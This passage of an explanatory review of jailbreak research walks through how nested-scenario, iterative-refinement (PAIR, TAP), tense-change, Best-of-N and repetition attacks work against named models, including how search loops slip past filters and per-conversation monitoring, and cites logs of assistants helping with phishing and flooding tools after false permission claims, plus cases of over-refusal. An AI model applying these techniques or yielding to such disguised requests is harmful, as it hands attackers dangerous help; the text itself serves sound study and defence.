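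The filter results are harder to interpret. OpenAI's moderation service rated all of GPT-4's fictional answers safe, and Llama Guard, an open filter model, passed 96.9% of them, including every one that the judge had given top marks. Li and colleagues conclude that the fiction evaded the filters. Alternatively, the judge may have scored the answers too high, and many of them may have contained nothing worth blocking. Subject experts would need to read the answers to settle this.

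Adding a safety reminder to the prompt lowered GPT-4's score to 21.6% and GPT-4o's to 20.8%, close to the minimum, but raised GPT-3.5's from 55.6% to 60.4%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that act on the prompt, likewise found that every defence designed for single messages made results worse in at least one setting. A second defence, which shows the model examples of refusing, worked about as well as the reminder on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It also caused refusals of ordinary requests for stories, so the novelist would again be worse off.

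### Newer models

*Jailbreaking LLMs via Semantically Relevant Nested Scenarios with Targeted Toxic Knowledge* (Xu, Gao and Dou, October 2025) reported that another nested method succeeded on average 96.69% of the time against six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the same comparison, DeepInception's success rate ranged from 14% to 70%.

Results on later models vary widely by provider. *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* (2026) compares published attacks using JailbreakBench requests and counts only answers that received the judge's highest mark.

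| Target model | ReNeLLM | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 29% | 0.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 0% |

The 74% figure is uncertain, with a reported spread of 27 points either way. Still, requests nested in ordinary work continued to succeed when the older fictional method had almost stopped working. This may be because providers can more easily train a model to refuse requests framed as a peculiar kind of story than requests framed as everyday tasks.

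Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, found a similar divide when they allowed 80 calls to the target model per request. ReNeLLM succeeded on 87% of requests to GPT-4o and 12% to Claude Sonnet 4. Sending the plain request up to 80 times succeeded on 11% and 9%, respectively, so nesting added only three points on Claude. In pilot runs against the strongest commercial models, the attacks they tried had success rates close to zero. Luo and Han attribute this to the providers' extensive internal safety mechanisms, but the runs don't show how much of the protection came from the models' own refusals and how much from filters around them.

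## Iterative refinement: letting another model revise the prompt

Iterative refinement uses the target model's answers to revise the prompt, whereas persona modulation and nesting each start from one idea about how to disguise a request. Someone who keeps rewording a refused question about the secret sauce is doing this by hand. In the automated version, a language model writes the revisions, so the person doesn't need patience or skill.

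### Three roles in a loop

The best-known version is PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, which Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (October 2023). The attacker model receives a goal, such as getting the sauce recipe, and writes a prompt, which the target model answers. The judge reads both and decides whether the goal has been reached. If not, the program adds the prompt, the answer and the verdict to the attacker model's conversation, and the attacker model tries again.

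Only the attacker model has a record of earlier attempts. The target receives each prompt in a new conversation, so a cooking assistant that has refused forty requests can't detect that the next one is part of the same series. A safeguard that examines one conversation at a time can't detect the repetition either.

Refinement often produces the same disguises as the other jailbreak families. On Vicuna, role-play alone could produce 82 of PAIR's 88 successes, which means that much of what the search found was persona modulation.

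### Why the search is short

The usual automated attack before PAIR was GCG, a white-box method that attaches a string of mostly meaningless text to the request and uses the model's parameters to decide which parts of the string to change. In the comparison by Chao and colleagues, GCG ran for 500 rounds with 512 candidates in each, or about 256,000 queries per request, compared with at most 90 for PAIR. A PAIR jailbreak of Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents, while GCG needed nearly two hours on a specialised processor.

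PAIR needs so few queries because its attacker model works with whole sentences and can already phrase a request in many ways. The attacker model can also use the wording of a plain-language refusal. If the cooking assistant replies that it can't share house recipes, that reply shows which part of the request caused the refusal.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GCG, because 256,000 is its whole query budget, not the number it needed to first succeed. GCG also runs on the attacker's own copy of a model, so no provider sees the search, whereas PAIR's queries to a commercial model all pass through the provider's systems.

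It is less clear how much of PAIR's speed comes from feedback. PAIR was most likely to succeed on the first or second attempt in a conversation, and it writes the first attempt before getting any feedback. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, provides a better test by giving an attacker model the same number of queries either as independent tries or as a sequence in which it could learn from each result. The attacker succeeded more often with the sequence, and this advantage grew with the number of queries. However, the task was to make a model break its developer's instructions, and the attacker's tool could return word probabilities that an ordinary user wouldn't see.

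### What "twenty queries" counts

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, using Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker. The first two columns of figures below come from the July 2024 revision of their paper. The last two are calculated from them, assuming that every failed request used all 90 queries.

| Target model | Success rate | Queries per success | Queries per request, failures included | Total queries per request broken |
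|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 | 20 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 41 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 61 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 58 | 121 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 | 89 | about 2,200 |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 3% | 13.7 | 88 | about 2,900 |
| Claude 2 | 0% | none | 90 | none |

These models are all obsolete now, and small differences between them mean little. The same paper elsewhere lists PAIR's default setting on Vicuna at 93% and 13.0 queries.

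"Queries per success" averages only the successful searches. On GPT-4, the 48 successes took about 1,138 queries in total. If the 52 failed searches used 90 queries each, they added 4,680, or four fifths of the combined total of 5,818. That total works out to 58 queries for each request attempted, or 121 for each request successfully jailbroken.

The two counts describe different traffic a provider might see. Someone who gets one particular answer from GPT-4 has sent about 24 messages on average, while someone who works through the whole list has sent about 5,800, most of them refused or answered harmlessly. On Claude 2, the list would have produced 9,000 messages and no successful jailbreak. Better refusals therefore make an automated search easier to spot if someone reviews the account's activity as a whole, whether or not its rate of use is limited.

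*JailbreakBench* (2024), which shares several authors with the PAIR paper, provides a rough check on this arithmetic. In a run with the same attacker model and the same cap, PAIR broke 34% of the requests on GPT-4 and used an average of 51 queries per request, or 150 for each one broken. Some failed searches must have stopped early, because if all 66% had used the full 90 queries, they alone would have brought the average to 59. One likely reason is that attacks can't use the benchmark's judge during the search, so a search could end with an answer that PAIR's judge accepted and the benchmark's judge later rejected.

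An attacker can also run the search on a different model, where the target's provider can't see it. When Chao and colleagues reused prompts that had worked on Vicuna, 27% worked on GPT-4 and none worked on Claude 2. In the successful cases, GPT-4's provider would see a single message and none of the earlier attempts.

### Dropping weak candidates first

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, December 2023) describes Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP, which filters out some prompts before they reach the target. The attacker model writes several revisions at once, and an evaluator model discards those that have drifted from the original request. For example, if a revision of the secret sauce question now asks about sauces in general, sending it would waste a query because even a full answer would be useless. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the program keeps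 the most promising ones for the next round.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with PAIR on 50 requests from AdvBench, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Target model | TAP success | TAP queries per request | PAIR success | PAIR queries per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
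| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

These averages seem to include failed requests, since PAIR averages 60.0 queries on Llama 2 with no successes, so they can't be compared with the 23.7 in the earlier table. Dividing them by the success rate gives about 32 queries per successful jailbreak of GPT-4 for TAP and 66 for PAIR. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP sent twice as many queries as PAIR but needed fewer per success, about 194 against 229. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) allowed both methods 100 calls per request, and TAP again did better on GPT-4o, succeeding on 85.0% of requests against 78.5% for PAIR.

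Much of the reduction in queries comes from discarding off-topic prompts. Without that step, TAP needed 55.4 queries per request on GPT-4 Turbo instead of 22.5, and its success rate fell to 72%. The step also hides part of the search from the provider, because the discarded prompts are never sent to the target model.

The loop can adapt to a filter as well as to the model. Mehrotra and colleagues placed Llama Guard, an open filter model, between the target and the attacker, so that a flagged answer came back as a refusal. TAP's success rate on GPT-4o hardly changed, at 96%, but the average number of queries tripled to 50.0, which gave the provider more chances to notice the attack.

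### The judge inside the loop

PAIR stops when its judge reports a success, so the judge's errors affect both the query counts and the success rate. Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 100 prompt-answer pairs, about half of them jailbreaks, and took the majority label of three experts as correct.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers wrongly flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
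| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| List of refusal phrases | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Small BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |

The researchers chose Llama Guard as the judge, even though it missed nearly half the jailbreaks and GPT-4 agreed with the experts far more often. They considered it worse to count a harmless answer as a jailbreak than to miss a real one. Llama Guard is also open, so others can repeat the experiment with the same judge. The paper says it had the lowest rate of wrong flags, but the BERT classifier's rate was lower, although that classifier missed three quarters of the jailbreaks.

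PAIR reached a success rate of 88% on Vicuna even though its judge missed 47% of jailbreaks, because the search continues after a miss. With only one answer per request, the reported rate could not have exceeded 53%. The misses do lead to extra queries, and a person reading the answers would often have stopped sooner.

A wrong flag does more damage because it ends the search and is counted as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues warn in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) that choosing among many answers can amplify such errors. If Llama Guard had an independent 7% chance of wrongly flagging each of 90 refusals, almost every search would end in a false success. The Claude 2 result rules that out, because Llama Guard flagged none of about 9,000 answers. Wrong flags probably occur mainly when an answer partly complies with the request.

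*JailbreakBench* later repeated the comparison with 300 examples. Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the jailbreaks, and the benchmark's team switched to Llama 3 70B as the judge, which missed 5.5% and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the other answers. With the new judge, PAIR's measured success rate was lower on GPT-4, at 34%, but higher on GPT-3.5, at 71%. No simple correction can therefore make the figures measured with Llama Guard accurate.

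The problem persists with current models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran PAIR against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had a panel of five models check every success reported by the scorer inside the loop. The panel confirmed a success only if at least four models agreed that the answer was harmful. It confirmed 15.5% of the reported successes, which lowered the measured success rate from about 49% to 7.66%.

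### The same loop as a safety test

Developers use this loop for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes the basic arrangement with the same three roles: one model writes attacks, the target answers, and an evaluator decides which attacks worked. Automation complements human testers because it can cover far more prompts, while people are more inventive and can concentrate on what real users are likely to type. The company behind the cooking assistant could run such a test before every update to check that the new version still keeps the recipe secret.

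OpenAI has built the loop into training. In GPT-Red, an attacker model and several defender models learn at the same time. The attacker earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure. The defenders earn theirs by resisting the attack while still completing the user's original task, because otherwise they could win by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new weaknesses, which become the next training examples.

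Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI has used increasingly strong versions of the attacker to train each of its main models since GPT-5.2. In scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection contest, GPT-Red found more working attacks than human testers. Its training focused on prompt injection, so those results are weaker evidence about jailbreaks typed by users, although the paper lists jailbreaks as a second area of work.

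A developer running the loop has advantages that an outside attacker lacks. The developer's test account won't be suspended, and they can run the test with the product's filters on or off to find out which layer failed. They can also use the failed attempts to learn what an automated search looks like in the logs.

### What a stronger attacker model changes

In the original PAIR experiments against Vicuna, Mixtral as the attacker model succeeded on 88% of requests, Vicuna itself on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%. Chao and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 did worst partly because of its own safety training.

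Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, removed that complication by using attacker models whose refusal training had been undone. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with four methods, including PAIR and TAP. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Scores on the social science parts of the exam predicted success better than scores in science and engineering, possibly because writing these prompts resembles persuasion.

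The target's ability counted too, and what best predicted success was the gap between the two models. Panfilov and colleagues converted each exam score *p*, written as a fraction, to its logit, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and subtracted the target's logit from the attacker's. Their typical fitted curve is

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

The predicted success rate is 31% when the attacker and target have equal scores. It rises to 71% if the attacker scores 80% and the target 60%, and falls to 8% if those scores are reversed. These predictions are for the most successful of the four methods for each pair, with up to 25 attempts per request.

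A chat product can therefore become less safe without changing. When someone releases a stronger open model, the gap shifts in the attacker's favour, and old test results no longer describe the risk. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems after such releases.

A better judge inside the loop helped pick out the best prompt but made almost no difference to the success rate when all 25 attempts counted. Four early Llama models were exceptions to the curve. They resisted much better than their exam scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. That training also made the Llama 2 models sometimes refuse harmless requests, so PAIR's 4% success rate on Llama 2 may partly reflect over-blocking.

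Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can run an attack with much less setup. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four of them hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models. They reported an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of 70 harmful requests received the highest harm score in at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairings. Individual attackers' success rates ranged from 12.86% to 90% across all the targets. The weakest, Qwen3 235B, often revealed its plan or lost track of its role, so general ability alone doesn't make a model a good attacker. Claude 4 Sonnet gave answers with the highest harm score to only two of the 70 requests, whichever model was attacking. Because the targets saw the whole conversation, the experiment is closer to gradual escalation than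 to PAIR.

Comparisons between targets are hard to interpret unless the attacker stays the same. In Franco's tests, TAP succeeded on 5.02% of requests to Anthropic's Fable 5 and 8.75% of requests to the newer Fable 5.1, but the second round used a newer attacker model. The rise could reflect a weaker target, a stronger attacker, or both.

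## Simple rewrites and asking again

A simple rewrite rewords a request without adding a character or a surrounding task, and it often takes no skill. If the cooking assistant won't reveal the secret sauce recipe, a customer might ask more politely, or ask how the kitchen made the sauce in its early days. People routinely reword questions in ordinary conversation, so a filter can use little besides the request itself to detect an attack.

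The customer could also send exactly the same question again, since the model might answer differently by chance. Most experiments mix repeating with rewording, because they try many rewordings and count a success if any of them works. A high success rate alone therefore doesn't show that the new wording made the difference.

### When the model rewords the question itself

Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, tested whether a chat model would tone down a question it refuses and then answer the new version. For up to 25 rounds, the target model rephrased the question and then received its rewrite as a new request. The 390 test questions, on 13 subjects, came from Shen and colleagues. For comparison, Takemoto sent each question 25 times unchanged, tried 24 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online, and ran PAIR for up to 25 attempts.

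| Target model | Unchanged question | Shared prompts | PAIR | Simple rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.4% | 51.3% | 72.8% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4 | 46.9% | 35.4% | 84.6% | 85.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 55.9% | 45.6% | 84.1% | 83.3% |

Successful searches took 3.1 to 4.1 rounds on average. Each round needs two calls to the target model, one to rephrase and one to answer, so a successful search used about six to eight calls on average.

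The models answered a surprisingly large share of the unchanged questions, partly because many of them weren't harmful. All three models answered nearly every unchanged question about political lobbying. The questions about illegal activity are a better test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered none of these in 25 unchanged tries, but rewording succeeded on 60% of them with GPT-3.5 and 70% with GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure may rest on only ten questions, since all its results by subject are multiples of 10%. On a second set of 50 openly harmful requests, rewording succeeded on 72% to 88%, depending on the model.

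Rewording also held up better than the shared prompts when the model changed. Between March and November 2023, the shared prompts' success rate fell from 77.2% to 51.3% across versions of GPT-3.5, while rewording stayed above 80%. A provider can train a model against a prompt circulating online, but each rewording is new. The reworded questions were on average only 2.5 words longer than the originals on GPT-3.5, so their length would do little to identify them. A reminder to behave responsibly lowered rewording's success rate only from 81.0% to 75.4%.

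### A change of tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) isolates the effect of wording more clearly. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench as a question about the past, up to 20 times. The judges included GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, and the latter was instructed to call an answer unsafe only if it contained specific details.

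| Target model | Plain request, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama judge | Future tense, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |

On GPT-4o, the first past-tense question succeeded 57% of the time. Repetition can't explain that result, so the change of wording must have had a large effect.

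Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the weakness mainly to refusal training with few past-tense examples, a case of mismatched generalization. They contrast this with evidence that refusals learned in English carry over to other languages, although earlier work found refusals weaker in languages with little training text. They suggest, but did not test, that the difference arises because a model represents the same idea similarly in two languages but has to keep tenses distinct.

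Past-tense rewrites probably also work because most questions about history are legitimate. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason before they answer, often flagged a past-tense question as possibly harmful in their reasoning summaries, then answered it because it was historical. The models had detected the possible harm in those cases, so missing training examples can't be the whole explanation.

The GPT-4 judge counted successes on 78% of requests to o1-preview, but many of the answers were too general to be of much use. The o1 models also had an input filter, which, like the models, was weaker against past-tense requests. It blocked 78% of the plain requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

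Training on the missing past-tense examples largely fixed the problem. The researchers paired 394 past-tense versions of half the requests with refusals, mixed these with ordinary conversations, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on them. They then tested it on the other half of the requests.

| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense success rate | Harmless borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|
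| No further training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model learned to refuse past-tense requests it had not seen in training, but the first training mix that brought the success rate to zero also made it refuse over a fifth of the harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more training data would improve this trade-off. The fix also covers only a rewording the developer already knows about.

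### Why the same request can get different answers

A chat model generates its words partly by chance, so whether it refuses also depends partly on chance. Suppose a customer asks for the sauce recipe, and the assistant has a 97% chance of opening with an apology and a 3% chance of opening with the first ingredient. Either opening makes a matching continuation more likely, so most customers get a refusal and a few get the recipe. Rewording the question changes those probabilities, and asking again gives the customer another chance to get the recipe.

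A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses each word. At zero, the software always chooses the most likely word, although small differences in the hardware's arithmetic can still change the answer.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge sorted every answer into refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got answers in more than one category. Some of that variation came from the judge, which occasionally gave identical answers different labels. When Larsen merged partial help with one of the other categories, the average share of requests with answers in more than one category fell from 24.9% to between 11.4% and 17.8%.

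The instability was concentrated where the rules are unclear. In Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright requests fell below Larsen's stability threshold of 16 matching results out of 20, while none of the 15 self-harm requests did.

Only 13% of the combinations of request and model produced full help within 20 tries. Larsen also calculated that, among those, the median request needed an expected two tries. This means that the model gave full help about half the time, so it can hardly be said to have refused normally.

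### Thousands of altered copies

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) combined rewording and repetition on a much larger scale. A program made small random changes to a request that left it readable, then sent up to 10,000 altered copies, stopping if one produced a harmful answer. The test used 159 requests from HarmBench, another standard set. GPT-4o flagged possible successes, and the researchers checked all of them by hand. They counted an answer as a success even if it gave only part of the harmful information.

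Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked once with the unaltered wording. The rate rose to 41% with 100 altered copies of each request and 78% with 10,000. GPT-4o's rate rose from 50% with 100 copies to 89% with 10,000, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's reached 50% with 10,000. The researchers turned off Gemini's optional safety filter. These figures don't measure what a product with limits on use would have allowed.

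Success grew steadily but ever more slowly. Hughes and colleagues fitted it with a power law,

−log(ASR) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*),

where *N* is the number of copies per request, and *a* and *b* are constants for each model. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a *b* of about 0.28, which means that ten times as many copies cut −log(ASR) roughly in half. The curve runs from 41% at 100 copies through about 62% at 1,000 to 78% at 10,000. A developer can use such a curve to estimate risk without sending every message. Fits to the first 1,000 copies predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

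This growth is much slower than independent tries at a single request would produce. If all 159 requests had been equally hard, a 41% success rate after 100 copies would have become more than 99% after 1,000. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference using the same data. The chance of success on each request does rise at the fast rate, but the requests differ enormously in difficulty. The easy ones succeed early, and the average then depends on a few that almost never succeed. Llama 3 8B fits this account, since every request eventually succeeded against it and its success rate rose faster than a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law at all, because the exponent drifts as the number of tries increases.

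The random changes made the attack more successful than repetition alone. With 500 altered copies per request, the success rates were 24% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 56% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 68% on GPT-4o. The reported improvements over 500 unchanged copies imply that plain repetition succeeded on only about 7% of requests on Gemini, 3% on Claude and 19% on GPT-4o. The paper's text swaps the 56% and 68% figures, but its results at 100 and 10,000 copies fit the order given here better.

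Chance still played a large part. Resending the exact text that had worked produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time on average, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model would therefore usually refuse most of the "successful" prompts. Setting the temperature to zero lowered the final success rate by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points but didn't stop the attack, because the altered text supplied enough variation by itself.

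### Whether asking again is a jailbreak

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define a jailbreak attempt as a transformation of a harmful prompt, including one that leaves the prompt unchanged. They tried 160 unaltered prompts 50 times each on Llama 2 7B, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 published jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that a new method should have to beat simply repeating the prompt for the same number of tries.

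That is a fair demand, but the 83% figure overstates how well repetition works in a normal product. The researchers used a temperature of 2.0, far above ordinary settings, and noted that many of the prompts weren't really harmful. Repetition worked much less well in the Best-of-N study and in Luo and Han's tests of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

Repeating a question until the model answers is a jailbreak if the model normally refuses that question. If the cooking assistant refuses the sauce question 97 times out of 100, a customer who keeps asking until it answers has jailbroken it. If it refuses only half the time, the customer has found a gap in the refusal training. Both are problems for the provider. Better training can close the gap, while a rare failure may also call for a check on the answers or a limit on repeated attempts.

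A tester who tries each request once will miss many of these rare failures. If the assistant reveals the recipe one time in 50, it will pass a single test 98% of the time. If 1,000 customers each ask once, about 20 of them will get the recipe. Larsen found that a single test of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority of 20 results 92.5% of the time. Even the majority result is a lenient standard for security, since a request that gets 19 refusals and one harmful answer still counts as refused.

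Repeated attempts raise the success rate of some attacks much more than others. On Claude Sonnet 4, Luo and Han found that one published attack succeeded on 11.93% of requests when scored once and 44% within the query limit. For another, the figures were 1.67% and 2%. A tester can't know how much repetition matters for a given attack without repeating the test. Larsen recommends at least three runs per request for a benchmark and ten or more before deciding whether to release a model. The runs should also use the product's temperature setting, because single tests were much more reliable at a temperature of zero than at one.

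### What attackers typed

Laboratory studies show which jailbreaks can work, but not what people do in practice. In August 2026, Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs recovered from attackers' machines. The attackers had used AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

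Most attackers simply said that they had permission or owned the system in question, and the model complied. Some split up their work or gave the model a persona, but the analysts found no sophisticated encoding.

In one case, someone wanted to send bulk email disguised as account notices to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the plan was close to phishing. When the sender claimed that the recipients were former users of his own site, the model withdrew its objection and made up an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies' customers. In another case, a man building a tool to flood websites with traffic said he was testing his own network. The model began to resist only after it had delivered a working version.

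Refusals sometimes held. Several models would not test a company's systems without proof of authorization, although in some conversations users only had to repeat that they were authorized. After firm refusals, one attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work.

Cisco Talos gives no success rate, and its sample consists of people who left their logs exposed, so more careful attackers may work differently. Some of the users appeared to be legitimate security researchers, whose requests looked much like the attackers'.

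Controlled tests suggest that persuasion works less often on recent models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which reports the same TAP results as Franco's paper, also tested single messages that reworded a request persuasively. These succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. The results may differ from the logs because the requests were different. Whether a model should help test a network for weaknesses depends on whether the user has permission, but permission is irrelevant to a request that is harmful whoever makes it.

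A false claim of permission therefore exploits a sensible rule. The text doesn't show whether the customer really owns the restaurant, and a model that refuses everyone who claims to own it also refuses the real owner. Cisco Talos uses the term "safety penalty" for the harm that such refusals do to defenders. In July 2026, for example, while Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was investigating a breach of its own systems, its main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data.

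## How many queries, and what counts as success

Success rates for different jailbreaks are hard to compare because researchers allow different numbers of tries and apply different standards of success. An attack that succeeds on 90% of requests may have had one try at each request or a hundred. "Success" may mean that the model gave usable instructions, or only that its answer contained no apology.

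### Success within a budget

A success rate is easier to interpret when it comes with a query budget, the maximum number of calls to the target model allowed for each request. He et al. report the attack success rate at a budget of *B* calls, written ASR@*B*, which is the share of requests with at least one success in the first *B* answers. They also report the average number of calls per request, counting calls up to the first success, or all *B* calls if the request fails.

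Suppose a tester tries to get ten secret recipes out of the cooking assistant, with a budget of 100 calls for each. Eight attempts succeed on the fifth call and two never succeed. ASR@100 is 80%, and the average is (8 × 5 + 2 × 100) / 10 = 24 calls per recipe. As with PAIR on GPT-4, the failed attempts use most of the calls.

Every answer from the target model counts as a call, including refusals and blocked answers. He and colleagues record calls to the attacker model separately. They chose target calls as the common measure because every black-box attack has to make them and providers can see and limit them. Computing power would be harder to use, since outsiders can only estimate how much a commercial model needs for an answer.

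Earlier papers used less consistent units. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 attacks on nine models and found that papers defined "step" differently. A step in GCG is one round of optimization, while a step in TAP is one query to the target, not counting calls to TAP's evaluator. *JailbreakRadar* instead counted each change to the prompt as a step and allowed most attacks 50 steps per request. This makes the comparison fairer, but a provider can't see how often someone changes a prompt before sending it.

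### How a small risk adds up

If one try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. When *K* tries are independent, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *K* times. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has a 1% chance of success per try and makes 90 tries, the most that PAIR used in its original tests. The probability that all 90 fail is 0.99^90, or about 40%, so the attacker succeeds about 60% of the time. With 400 tries, the attacker succeeds 98% of the time. The success rate rises only because the attacker makes more tries, since the chance of a harmful answer to any one message stays at 1%.

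A provider can also use the formula to work out how safe a model needs to be. To keep an attacker's chance of success in 90 tries below 5%, the model would have to give a harmful answer no more than about once in 1,750 tries. Or the provider could leave the chance per try at 1% and stop the attacker after five tries, which keeps the overall chance of success to 4.9%.

The formula works for a single request sent repeatedly in new conversations. It works less well for a set of requests because, as the Best-of-N results showed, some succeed much more easily than others. On GPT-4, one nested prompt from ReNeLLM succeeded on 58.9% of the requests Ding and colleagues tested. If every request had the same chance of success, six prompts would have succeeded on 1 − 0.411^6, or 99.5%, but the measured rate was 96.0%. About 21 of the 520 requests failed with all six prompts, compared with the two or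 three expected from the formula.

If half the requests always succeed and the other half never do, the success rate is 50% after one try and still 50% after six, but the formula gives 98% for six tries. Putting an average success rate into the formula overstates the result whenever requests differ in difficulty and each request's chance of success stays the same across tries. If the attacker uses refusals to improve later tries, the formula can instead understate the result.

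### Eleven attacks with the same budget

He and colleagues reran 11 known attacks with up to 100 calls per request and used Llama Guard 4 to judge the answers. The targets were GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and two sizes of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model. The Llama models and this version of GPT-4o date from mid-2024 and gpt-oss from August 2025, so all are well behind current models.

The table shows five of the attacks on 200 requests from HarmBench. Best-of-N sends randomly altered copies of a request. The calls-per-success column leaves out failed requests and is calculated from the two columns before it.

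| Attack | Success, average of five models | Average calls | Calls per success | Success on GPT-4o | Success on gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 98.7% | 3.9 | 3 | 98.5% | 97.0% |
| Best-of-N | 81.3% | 42.5 | 29 | 54.5% | 71.0% |
| TAP | 70.3% | 40.3 | 15 | 85.0% | 22.5% |
| PAIR | 60.8% | 47.8 | 14 | 78.5% | 30.5% |
| DeepInception | 24.1% | not given | not given | 34.0% | 0.0% |

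DeepInception has no call counts because it consists of eight fixed templates, each tried once, so it can't use the rest of the budget.

Best-of-N and TAP used almost the same number of calls on average, because Best-of-N took about twice as long to succeed but failed less often. TAP led Best-of-N by 30 points on GPT-4o but trailed it by 48 on gpt-oss-120b.

The success rate also depended on the choice of requests. DeepInception's success rate against GPT-4o was 34% on HarmBench but 65% on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. Separate teams can also get different results for the same attack. Luo and Han, who allowed 80 calls, measured an 87% success rate for ReNeLLM against GPT-4o.

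He and colleagues also recorded how success grew with the budget. These are averages for the same five models on JailbreakBench.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

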